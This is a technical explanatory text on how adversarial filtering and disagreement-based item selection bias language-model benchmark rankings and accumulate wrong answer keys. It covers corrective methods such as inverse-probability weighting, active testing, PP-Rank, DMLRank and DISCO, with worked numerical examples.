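Selecting items on which two systems disagree applies the same rule to both, even if the result can favour one of them. A common way to make a benchmark harder is to keep the items that a particular system fails, but that rule itself treats the systems unequally.

If the evaluator reuses the answers that system A gave during selection, A cannot win a contest, as in the earlier example with 100 questions. Without ties, A's fitted score has no lower bound, because Ford's condition fails. With ties counted as half-wins, B gets $(1+b)/2$ of the points, where $b$ is B's accuracy on the same items. If B solves one in ten, it leads A by 35 Elo points, even if B fails every item that A got right during selection.

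Running A again on the selected items avoids this extreme result, because a language model often gives a different answer on a second attempt. A's new score is still lower than its score on the whole pool. How the new score compares with other systems' scores depends on whether they fail the same items.

### Filtering old items and writing new ones

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies two ways of building such a test. Adversarial filtering removes from an existing set the items that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items while the adversary answers them live, and try to write ones it gets wrong.

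In the simplest filter, the adversary attempts each item once. AFLite, the filter that Phang and colleagues tested, instead uses the adversary to convert each item into a list of numbers, the adversary's internal representation of the text. It then trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the training data, and removes the items that most of the classifiers label correctly. It repeats this until few items are easy enough to remove. The adversary never answers an item itself, but which items survive depends on its weaknesses.

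Writers who test items against a live model get immediate feedback, so one who finds a weakness can write many items that exploit it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected questions this way on a large scale. The benchmark has 2,500 questions by experts in many academic fields. Several language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, tried to answer each question when it was submitted. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced questions that the models failed to answer correctly.

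### Testing the failed system again

Suppose A and B each answer 90% of the items correctly in one half of a pool and 30% in the other half, so both are right 60% of the time overall. The evaluator runs A once on every item and keeps the 40% that it fails. Seven-eighths of these come from the half that A finds hard. If the evaluator now tests A afresh on the kept items, its expected score is

$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 30\% + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 90\% = 37.5\%$$

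If the same half is hard for B, it also scores 37.5%, and the comparison is fair. If B's hard half is unrelated to A's, B still scores its usual 60%. B then wins 37.5% of their contests, A wins 15% and the rest are ties. This puts B 80 Elo points ahead of A, although the two are equally accurate on unselected items.

The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ be the chances that A and B answer item $x$ correctly, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ over the pool. An item stays in the test with probability $1-a(x)$. If each attempt is independent of the others once the item is given, the expected scores on the kept items are

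$$\text{A: } \bar a - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{1-\bar a} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \bar b - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{1-\bar a}$$

The variance measures how unevenly difficult the items are for A, and the covariance measures how far the items that are difficult for A are also difficult for B. Filtering preserves the gap between A and B only if the variance equals the covariance. In the table, B's accuracy over the whole pool is always 60%.

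| B's accuracy in A's easy half | B's accuracy in A's hard half | A on kept items | B on kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 45% | 37.5% | 48.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 37.5% | 30.0% |

The last row shows that filtering against A can lower B's accuracy more than A's. This happens when the same items are hard for both systems but B's accuracy varies more between easy and hard items.

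A stricter filter doesn't remove the bias. If the evaluator keeps only items that A fails twice in a row, 98% of those items come from A's hard half, and A's score on a third attempt drops to 31.2%. B still scores 60% if its failures are unrelated to A's.

A's score also rises from zero on the first run to 37.5% on the second, although A hasn't changed. Similarly, the models that had filtered HLE's questions scored slightly above zero when Phan and colleagues tested them again. A successor to A with the same overall accuracy but different weaknesses would score 60%, which would look like an improvement of 22.5 points over A's second score.

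Real systems share their failures more on some tests than on others. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) made 23 reasoning tasks harder until two reference models scored below 70% on each. Most of these tasks were also hard for other models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored above 70% on four tasks and DeepSeek R1 on three. But even a model that scored below 70% on every task could have benefited from not being a reference model.

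*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found less overlap in a test of 85 visual puzzles, on which people averaged 96%. The best of six frontier models, GPT-5.5, solved nine, and the sets of puzzles that the models solved overlapped only weakly. If an evaluator kept only the 76 puzzles that GPT-5.5 failed and reused its answers, GPT-5.5 would fall from first place to a score of zero, while the other models would lose few of their successes.

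### The 2021 experiment

Phang and colleagues measured the bias with four data sets and 18 language models, all tiny by current standards. In MNLI and SNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers used each model in turn as the adversary for AFLite, then tested all 18 on the filtered data. They trained separate copies of each model for filtering and testing, so any special disadvantage for the adversary had to come from the base model that the two copies shared.

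Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. On MNLI, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary (random guessing would give about 33%). The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on the two common-sense tests, but on MNLI and SNLI this pattern disappeared with the strongest adversaries.

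Part of this instability may be noise. Phang and colleagues point out that if most of the remaining items are too hard for every model, scores bunch together near chance and a few answers can change a model's rank. With 18 models spread over ten percentage points, neighbouring scores are about 0.6 points apart on average, while the standard error of each score on a 1,000-item test would be about 1.5 points.

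*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found that several tools for measuring social bias gave unreliable rankings of ten frontier models. Adding six weaker models raised the reliability of one tool from 0.39 to 0.71 and of two others by less, which suggests that the frontier models had been too similar to rank reliably. That explanation doesn't fit the MNLI result, because Phang and colleagues' models ranged from 60% to 91% on the full set before the filter narrowed that range.

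When the adversary and the tested model shared a base model, no model's rank rose, and all but the weakest fell several places. Noise doesn't explain this either, because random reshuffling would have moved some of the weaker models up.

The two data sets that people wrote against live models support the same conclusion, though only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for them. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, a test in the style of MNLI, writers worked against RoBERTa-Large. Most other models later scored at about chance on these items, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below it. A test that is merely too hard for a model should produce a score near chance, so RoBERTa-Large's lower score means the writers had collected its particular mistakes.

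Annotators also disagreed more about the items that survived filtering, and the stronger the adversary, the more they disagreed. Every test item in MNLI and SNLI has labels from five annotators, at least three of whom had to agree. When they split 3–2, only 60% of their labels match the official one. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether such items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggested filtering with several adversaries to reduce the bias against any one of them, but expected that contentious items would still be overrepresented.

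### How current benchmarks filter

Phang and colleagues advised against using the model that filtered a test to measure the test's difficulty. Phan and colleagues nevertheless list HLE's filtering models in the same table as models that had no part in the filtering, even though the process put the filtering models at a disadvantage.

The question writers for *FrontierScience*, OpenAI's benchmark of expert science questions, discarded or changed tasks that OpenAI's internal models solved, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) expect the test to be biased against those models. GPT-5.2 still came first on the 100 olympiad-style questions, scoring 77% to Gemini 3 Pro's 76%. A one-point lead on 100 questions is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is better, but if it shares weaknesses with the internal models, the filter understates its lead. Readers outside OpenAI can't check how closely GPT-5.2 is related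 to the internal models.

Other developers filter with models from several companies. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, grouped into settings, and kept the settings where Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest average scores. Averaging avoids selecting tasks against one company's model alone, but a model not used in the filtering would still have an advantage over all three.

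MathArena, a platform that tests language models on mathematics, took the idea furthest with its Apex set. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Apex contains 12 competition problems that none of the models tested in August 2025 had solved. Those models therefore all score zero on their recorded answers, and any later model can only match or beat them. The set can show that a later model solves problems the earlier ones did not, but it provides little evidence of how much better that model is in general.

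The bias reverses when developers keep the items that a model handles well. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes training problems that were accepted only if GPT-5 solved them, and warns that using them as a benchmark would favour related models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) keeps harmful medical questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. It checks for bias by comparing each family's safety score with the average score of three models that weren't used for filtering. The same check would work for a filter based on failures, where models from the filtering families should score too low. However, it can't separate bias from ability, because the outside models may simply be better or worse.

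Another approach is to select the same number of items against each model. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) used a program to search for questions that drew biased answers from several language models, aiming for 50 questions per model for each attribute, such as race. Some models gave biased answers so rarely that the program stopped before reaching the target. If it had reached the target for every model, the question counts would not have shown how rarely those models failed, because they would have contributed as many questions as a model that fails constantly.

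The most direct handicap doesn't last, because the models used to filter a benchmark soon become obsolete. Their successors could inherit their weaknesses, but on HLE any such effect is too small to keep them from leading. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the original questions, and the top three were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. All three come from companies whose earlier models were used to filter the questions.

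### How wrong answer keys accumulate

A question with a wrong answer key passes a failure filter almost automatically, since a system that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose a share $e$ of the pool is flawed in this way and every flawed item counts as a failure. If the system fails a share $f$ of the sound items, the flawed share among its failures is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)f}$$

The table assumes that 2% of the original pool is flawed.

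| System's failure rate on sound items | Flawed share of the items it fails |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 67% |

Better filtering models therefore leave a test with a higher share of wrong answer keys. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts at HLE questions had a wrong key, those 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 that the models failed. Human reviewers then had to catch these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full. The 29% estimate comes from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature. Phan and colleagues later reported a lower rate from their own check, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

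Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. They found 668 sound as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The effect on scores is smaller than these figures would imply, because some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, and graders don't use the explanation.

The clearest sign that faulty questions accumulate among those a system fails comes from HLE's physics questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of them, chosen without regard to whether any current model had failed them, and found a wrong or unphysical answer key in 16. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reviewed the 98 text-only physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in up to five attempts. They attributed 86 of these failures to the benchmark, four to the grading and eight to the model.

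Ansari and colleagues used a broader standard than the other review, also counting ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. Even by that standard, the 86 flawed questions are 43% of all 202 text-only physics questions and 88% of those that GPT-5.6-Sol failed. Their labels are open to dispute, because the reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case. Across four benchmarks, two reviewers of the same question also disagreed 29% of the time, which required a third opinion.

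Grading errors accumulate in the same way. On PHYBench, a set of physics problems with algebraic answers, Ansari and colleagues attributed 40 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 56 failures to the automatic grader. In one case, it gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt6)$ because the key had the equivalent $\sqrt6\,P/18$. Across the four benchmarks they audited this way, only 12 of 250 failures were the model's own mistakes.

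The same concentration makes failures a good place to look for mistakes in a test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models on statistics exams, rechecked every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The method can't find a wrong key that most models match.

### What correcting the keys does to a ranking

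If no system ever matches a wrong answer key, every system scores zero on the flawed items, so the gaps between systems shrink but their order stays the same. Wrong keys are riskier on multiple-choice questions, where a system can match them by guessing. On a question with five options and a wrong key, a perfect system scores zero and a random guesser scores 20% on average. If 88% of a test consisted of such questions and the rest were sound, the guesser would beat the perfect system by 20% to 12%. Most HLE questions require a specific answer that is hard to guess, which reduces this risk.

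Zhai and colleagues' corrections raised the scores of seven models on the text-only questions by about 8 to 12 points. They broke one tie but otherwise left the models' order unchanged. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, however, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first as its accuracy increased from 14% to 52%.

Ansari and colleagues' results depend on which questions the experts checked. The scores are average accuracy before and after correction.

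| Benchmark | Questions checked | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| HLE physics | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, whatever the model answered | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

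In the first two rows, the experts removed flawed questions only from among those that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. Flawed questions that it had passed but another model had failed stayed in the test. This again selects items by one system's failures, but now the selection favours that system. On HLE physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 grew from a quarter of a point to three points, and on PHYBench it moved from last to first. The PHYBench change is due in large part to the new grader, and the corrected PHYBench scores are within three points of one another. Ansari and colleagues reply that GPT-5.6-Sol often gave a correct answer to a question whose key was wrong, so the removed items were not simply ones it could not solve. That justifies removing them, but a fair comparison would also require checking the questions that only the other models had failed.

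For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, two sets of advanced physics problems, the choice of questions to check did not depend on GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. The experts also repaired most flawed questions instead of dropping them. These three models kept the same order after the corrections on both sets. But Kimi K3, an open model, went from half a point ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol on the original CMT-Benchmark to three points behind after the corrections, a difference of one or two questions out of 49.

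## Recovering the ranking for the whole item population

If a test contains the wrong mix of items, correcting the answer keys doesn't help. Weighting the items can correct the mix if the evaluator knows how likely each one was to enter the test. An item with a selection probability of 0.02 counts fifty times, because on average only one in fifty such items gets in, and an item with a probability of 0.5 counts twice. Arena's weights for pairs of systems work the same way. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026), which also weights pairs, credits the idea to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

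Suppose systems A and B answer a pool of 10,000 questions, and on 1,100 of them exactly one system is right. A program rates 100 of these disagreements as large and 1,000 as small. It includes each large one in the test with probability 0.5 and each small one with probability 0.02. The results list A's wins before B's.

| Disagreement | Questions in pool | Result in pool | Expected result in test | Weight | Weighted result |
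|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 30–70 | 15–35 | 2 | 30–70 |
| Small | 1,000 | 600–400 | 12–8 | 50 | 600–400 |
| Total | 1,100 | 630–470 | 27–43 | | 630–470 |

B leads by 81 Elo points without weights, but A leads by 51 with them, which matches its lead on all 1,100 questions. A wins 160 more of those questions than B, which makes it 1.6 percentage points more accurate over the whole pool.

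To see why this works in general, let $d_i$ be 1 if only A is right on item $i$, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. Let $s_i$ be the item's selection probability and $N$ the size of the pool. The estimated accuracy gap is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \text{ in the test}} \frac{d_i}{s_i}$$

Item $i$ adds $d_i/s_i$ when it enters the test, which happens with probability $s_i$. Its average contribution is therefore $d_i$, the same as if the evaluator had judged the whole pool.

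The estimate is right only on average. If the 20 small disagreements split 9–11 instead of 12–8, the weighted result puts B ahead by 620 to 480. The standard error of the estimated gap is 2.2 points, which is larger than the gap itself. Seventy questions drawn at random from the 1,100 would have given a standard error of 1.3 points. Weighting removes the bias caused by favouring large disagreements, but not the loss of precision.

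### Why weighting cannot repair a top-k test

For the method to work, the evaluator must know the selection probabilities, and only items whose results are already certain may have a probability of zero.

Someone who picks questions because they look interesting has no selection probabilities to report, though these can sometimes be estimated. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* uses each option's visible features to model the chance that it comes up for consideration, then multiplies the chances for two options to get the chance of that pair. If the model is wrong, the weights are wrong too, so it is safer to let a program draw the items with probabilities fixed in advance.

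Items that have zero probability of being selected contribute nothing to the estimate, no matter how heavily the other items are weighted. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, prove that the resulting error equals the missing items' contribution to the average. In the example, A gains 2.0 points from the small disagreements. If the program never selects any of them, the estimate changes from a 1.6-point lead for A to a 0.4-point lead for B.

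Maximum-discrepancy selection violates this condition. If the evaluator selects the 100 questions with the largest disagreements, those questions have a selection probability of 1 and the other 1,000 have a probability of 0. Every question in the test then has a weight of 1, so weighting doesn't change B's 70–30 win.

No formula can recover the true gap from these test results. Suppose a second pool has the same 100 large disagreements, but B wins the small ones 600–400. The test results would be identical for both pools, so any formula would give the same answer, even though A is 1.6 points more accurate in the first pool and B is 2.4 points more accurate in the second. The evaluator can only say that the true gap lies between 9.6 points in A's favour and 10.4 in B's. The same problem affects the published competitions between language models and between reward models, which always took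 the items with the highest disagreement scores.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to make such a rule random. The program can turn the disagreement scores into probabilities, so that items with higher scores are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. Or it can sometimes draw an item uniformly at random and otherwise take the top-scoring one.

### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses weighted selection to estimate one system's average loss from a few labelled items. The loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the loss on every unlabelled item. The program draws an item with probability proportional to its predicted loss, a person labels it, and the program can retrain the surrogate on the new labels before drawing again. Every item has a minimum probability of being drawn, which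 keeps the weights from becoming too large.

The reason for sampling in proportion to the loss is easiest to see if the predictions are perfect. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on item $i$, and draw it with probability $q_i = \ell_i / \sum_j \ell_j$. The weighted loss is then

$$\frac{\ell_i}{N q_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ell_j$$

which is the average loss over the pool, whichever item comes up. A single label would be enough. Real predictions are imperfect, so the weighted losses vary, but they vary less if the surrogate is good.

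The program never draws the same item twice, so the probabilities change as the pool shrinks. To allow for this, Kossen and colleagues use an estimator that Farquhar and colleagues had devised. With $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ items, the estimate is the average of the $M$ observed losses after multiplying the $m$-th one by a weight $v_m$:

$$v_m = 1 + (u_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

Here $u_m$ is the $m$-th item's chance of being drawn under uniform sampling from the $N-m+1$ remaining items, divided by its actual chance $q_m$. If the program samples uniformly, every $u_m$ is 1 and so is every weight. The weights are also all 1 when the evaluator labels the whole pool. Otherwise, the estimate is still unbiased as long as every remaining item has a nonzero chance of being drawn, even if the surrogate is poor.

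Under the second of Farquhar and colleagues' randomised rules, the formula gives the top-scoring items very little weight. Suppose an evaluator can label 50 items from a pool of 1,000, and the program draws at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the top-scoring item. On the first draw, the top item would get a weight of 0.05 and any other item a weight of 9.6. About five randomly drawn items would therefore determine nearly the whole estimate.

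For image classifiers on the standard test sets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision. On the harder CIFAR-100, it needed about half as many. Kossen and colleagues found that without the weights, the estimates overstated the classifier's loss, because the sampling rule favors items the classifier is likely to get wrong. The choice of surrogate also mattered. When one classifier's own uncertainty guided the draws, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, probably because that uncertainty was a poor guide to the classifier's errors.

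Retraining a surrogate takes a lot of compute for large language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the surrogate can be a smaller language model that learns from examples in its prompt and needs no updating. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends unbiased active testing to tasks where a system generates its answer, also without training.

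### Adding cheap predictions

A strong model can often predict the labels for the whole pool at little expense. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses these predictions to measure whether the labelled sample is unusually hard or easy. It does not treat them as true labels, because the model's errors would then affect the result.

Let $\tilde\ell_i$ be the loss that the system would have on item $i$ if the predicted label were right, and $\tilde R$ the average of these predicted losses over the pool. The method replaces each observed loss $\ell_i$ in the estimator above with

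$$\ell_i - \lambda(\tilde\ell_i - \tilde R)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Over the whole pool, the term in brackets averages zero, so for any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are bad.

Suppose the predicted labels imply an error rate of 30% over the pool but 40% on the labelled sample, after weighting. The sample is then probably harder than the pool. If the system's actual error rate on the sample is 42%, the estimate is $42 - (40 - 30) = 32\%$ with $\lambda = 1$ and 37% with $\lambda = 0.5$.

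If the correction has a correlation of $\rho$ with the error of the uncorrected estimate, the best $\lambda$ multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, which has the same effect as collecting almost three times as many labels. A badly chosen $\lambda$ can increase the variance. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from the labels themselves, which adds a small bias that disappears as labels accumulate.

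They tested the method with up to 500 labels on four regression data sets and two sets of images. It usually had smaller errors than both random sampling and the 2021 version of active testing. On the images, the 2021 version did worse than random sampling, which they attribute to a surrogate that predicted the losses poorly. None of the tests included language models, and each measured the loss of one system at a time.

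### Weighting the votes behind a ranking

PP-Rank, the method of Sargent and colleagues, applies the same ideas directly to a ranking from human votes. Its target is the best-fitting scores when every pair of systems counts equally and the prompts come from a fixed population. The weighted equation for system $i$ is

$$\sum_{t} \frac{1}{s_t}\big[\,y_t - \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_{j_t})\,\big] = 0$$

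The sum covers the votes in which $i$ took part. The result $y_t$ is 1 if $i$ won, $j_t$ is its opponent, and $s_t$ is the chance that this pair would meet, given the prompt and all earlier votes. The equation is the ordinary Bradley-Terry balance between actual and expected wins, except that each vote is weighted by $1/s_t$.

Because $s_t$ may depend on the prompt, the weights also work when a scheduler reads the prompt before choosing a pair. In the earlier example, A beats B on 80% of coding prompts and 40% of the rest, and each kind makes up half of the population. Suppose 1,000 prompts of each kind arrive, and the scheduler shows A and B together on half of the coding prompts but only 2% of the others. A wins 400 of 500 votes on coding and 8 of 20 on the rest, so its unweighted win rate is 78%. Weighting each coding vote by 2 and each other vote by 50 gives A 800 + 400 = 1,200 wins out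 of 2,000, the correct 60%.

PP-Rank can also use a language model that predicts how people would vote. Suppose the predictor favours system A over system B on 70% of a large set of prompts without votes. On the prompts with votes, it favours A on 72%, but people favour A on only 62%. The predictor overrates A by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 60%. The method uses the data to set the strength of the correction, so in large samples, adding predictions never makes the scores less precise overall than using weighted votes alone.

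Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on ten language models. They used a reward model in place of voters so that they could compute the true target. Each run had 10,000 votes, and every scheduling rule chose a pair at random 10% of the time. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true gap between two models, for the pair with the lowest coverage.

| Rule for the other 90% of votes | Unweighted votes | Weighted votes | Predictions alone | PP-Rank |
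|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current top five | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Mostly closely matched pairs | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 0% | 87% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 0% | 88% |

Unweighted votes did well only under the 2024 rule, which samples pairs almost evenly. PP-Rank's squared errors were 30% to 36% smaller than those of weighted votes alone. A separate test measured how often the evaluator could establish which model was best. Weighted votes alone were enough in 38% of runs with random pairs and 52% when the schedule concentrated on the contenders. Adding the predictions raised the figure to 74%.

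The predictions can also save money by reducing how often an expensive system has to appear in random comparisons, but large savings require very accurate predictions. In a simulation with four systems priced between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens, PP-Rank matched the precision of weighted votes at 52.6% lower cost when the predictions equaled the true preference probabilities. The saving was 41% when the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with those probabilities, 14% at 0.71 and 2% at 0.32.

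The proof that some random sampling must continue is about how fast the error shrinks. Usually, four times as many votes halve the error. If a pair's chance of being compared shrinks to zero and people's votes are noisy, no well-behaved estimator of the pair's win rate can keep improving that fast.

If the chance of comparing a pair at vote $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$, the pair has about 200 comparisons after 10,000 votes and about 2,000 after a million. For two evenly matched systems, the standard error of the win rate falls from 3.5 to 1.1 percentage points. A hundred times as many votes therefore reduces the error by a factor of about three, whereas a constant sampling rate would reduce it by a factor of ten.

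### The formula behind the scores still matters

Weighting determines which population a ranking describes, but the evaluator must still choose how to turn win probabilities into scores. DMLRank, the method of Frauen and colleagues, lets the evaluator apply a Borda count, a Bradley-Terry projection or a version of Rank Centrality to the win probabilities on each prompt. The Bradley-Terry projection finds the scores whose differences are closest, in squared error, to the log-odds for all pairs. In this version of Rank Centrality, the imaginary walker moves to a rival at every step, and the probability of moving to each rival is proportional to that rival's chance of beating the current system.

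The formulas can give different results. In the earlier example of misfit, A beats B 51% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. If these probabilities hold on every prompt, the scores are as follows.

| Formula | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 55.5% | 69.5% | 25.0% | B |
| Bradley-Terry projection (Elo) | 26 | 125 | −151 | B |
| Rank Centrality (share of the walker's time) | 40% | 36% | 24% | A |

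The order of averaging can also change the ranking, even without sampling bias. In Sargent and colleagues' cost simulation, averaging the two systems' scores over prompts puts the first system ahead by 1 logit, or 174 Elo points. DMLRank's Bradley-Terry projection would estimate that lead. PP-Rank instead targets the scores fitted to the pooled votes, which put the second system ahead by 16 points.

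To estimate its scores, DMLRank trains a model to predict the win probabilities, applies the formula, and corrects the result using the prediction errors on the observed votes. It weights each error in inverse proportion to the chance of observing that vote, and more heavily if the formula is sensitive to that pair. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true scores in 85% to 97% of runs with the correction, compared with only 5% to 20% without it.

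Besides non-zero selection probabilities, DMLRank assumes that, for a given prompt, whether a vote is missing is unrelated to what the vote would have been. Voters who leave without voting when their favourite system does badly would violate this assumption. Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot remove the resulting bias, and that very small selection probabilities make the estimates unstable. Their method can also be used to choose which votes to collect. It favours pairs on which people are divided and to which the formula is sensitive, but gives every pair a minimum probability of selection. In simulations, its errors were 4% to 15% smaller than with random collection, but the margins of error overlapped.

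### Predicting the full score from disputed questions

An evaluator can also keep the questions with the largest disagreements but stop counting wins on them. *DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) uses reference systems that have already answered every question in a benchmark to learn how answers to a few disputed questions relate to the full score.

DISCO selects the questions on which the reference systems' answers vary most. It then records the probability each reference system gives to every answer option on those questions, compresses these probabilities into fewer numbers, and trains a model to predict a system's score on the full set of questions from them. A new system has to answer only the selected questions.

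Rubinstein and colleagues tested DISCO on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions on 57 subjects. They trained its predictor on older language models and tested it on 40 newer ones. Using only 100 questions cut the computation needed to evaluate a new model by 99.3%.

| The 100 questions | Source of the estimate | Average error (points) | Rank correlation with full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
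| Random | Accuracy on the 100 | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| Random | Learned predictor | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| Most disputed | Learned predictor | 1.07 | 0.987 |

The predictor reduces error more than the choice of questions does, but the choice of questions improves the ranking more. The saving doesn't include the roughly 3,284 GPU-hours used to run the reference systems. Each new model saves about 8.5 GPU-hours, so an evaluator who has to run the reference systems breaks even after 389 models. Developers who test hundreds of versions during training could reach that number. Some complete records are free to download, so evaluators who can use them don't need to run the reference systems.

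The argument for choosing disputed questions comes from information theory. Pick one of $M$ reference systems at random and look at its answer to question $i$. Let $p_i^m$ be system $m$'s probabilities for the answer options, $\bar p_i$ their average over systems, and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The information that the answer gives about the system's full score is

$$H(\bar p_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_i^m)$$

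This quantity is zero if all the systems give the same answer, and one bit if half confidently choose one answer and half another. It is large when systems are individually confident but disagree.

The proof assumes that no two reference systems have the same full score. Knowing a system's score is then equivalent to knowing which system it is, so any answer that helps identify the system counts as information about its score. Suppose four systems score 60.1%, 60.2%, 80.1% and 80.2%. One question separates the two weak systems from the two strong ones, and another separates the first and third from the second and fourth. Both questions give one bit of information, but the best guess of the score is off by 0.05 points after the first question and by 10 points after the second. The formula also treats each question separately, so the 100 best questions could all repeat the same information.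 The results on MMLU are therefore better evidence for DISCO than the proof is.

The argument against top-k tests also applies to DISCO. Two systems that give the same answer probabilities on the 100 questions receive the same prediction, even if they would perform differently on the other 13,900. The method works as long as answers on the selected questions relate to answers on the rest in a similar way for new systems and reference systems. A new architecture or training method could change that relation.

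The mapping can also fail for a system much stronger than the reference systems. DISCO's default predictor, a random forest, averages the reference systems' scores, so it cannot predict a score above the best of them. Rubinstein and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of their models and tested it on the top 30%. These all scored at least 8 points above the best reference model, so every prediction must have been at least 8 points too low. The rank correlation fell to 0.892, slightly above the 0.874 for plain accuracy on 100 random questions.

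Rubinstein and colleagues consider such a gap unrealistic, because early versions of a new model often score below existing ones. This is fair for tests during training, but a leaderboard also has to rank new systems that are stronger than any before them. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. All the methods did markedly worse when the new systems were stronger than the reference systems, and few then beat plain accuracy on a random sample. Zhang and colleagues report that one method, inspired by techniques that correct predictions with weighted observations, consistently beat it, though by a modest amount.

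Collecting more results from the new system may help more than adding reference systems. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new language model's scores on many benchmarks from a few of its own scores and those of older models. The typical error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 2.6 with ten, and adding known scores helped more than adding older models. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) makes reference data easier to gather because the older models don't have to have answered the same questions.

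DISCO also needs a fixed list of answer options and a probability for each, which rules out most open-ended tasks.

### Cheap designs that keep the target

If questions have an answer key, random sampling among the contested questions is simple and efficient. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues note that when a loss can be negative, the ideal is to draw items in proportion to its absolute size. For the accuracy gap between two systems, that quantity is $d_i$, whose absolute size is 1 if exactly one system is right and 0 otherwise. Every question that exactly one system gets right should therefore have the same chance of selection, however different the two outputs look. The evaluator can't identify those questions before seeing the key, but drawing uniformly from the contested questions gives them all the same chance.

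The table applies several designs to the pool of 10,000 questions from the start of the section, where A is 1.6 points more accurate.

| How the evaluator spends 70 judgments | Standard error of the accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Random questions from the whole pool | 3.9 |
| Disagreements with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 | 2.2 |
| The 35 largest disagreements and 35 random others | 1.7 |
| Random contested questions | 1.3 |
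| The 70 largest disagreements | Cannot be estimated |

Seventy judgments are too few to establish a lead of 1.6 points with any of these designs. Judging about 160 randomly chosen contested questions would reduce the standard error to 0.8 points, half of A's lead. Reaching the same standard error with questions drawn at random from the whole pool would take about 1,460 judgments.

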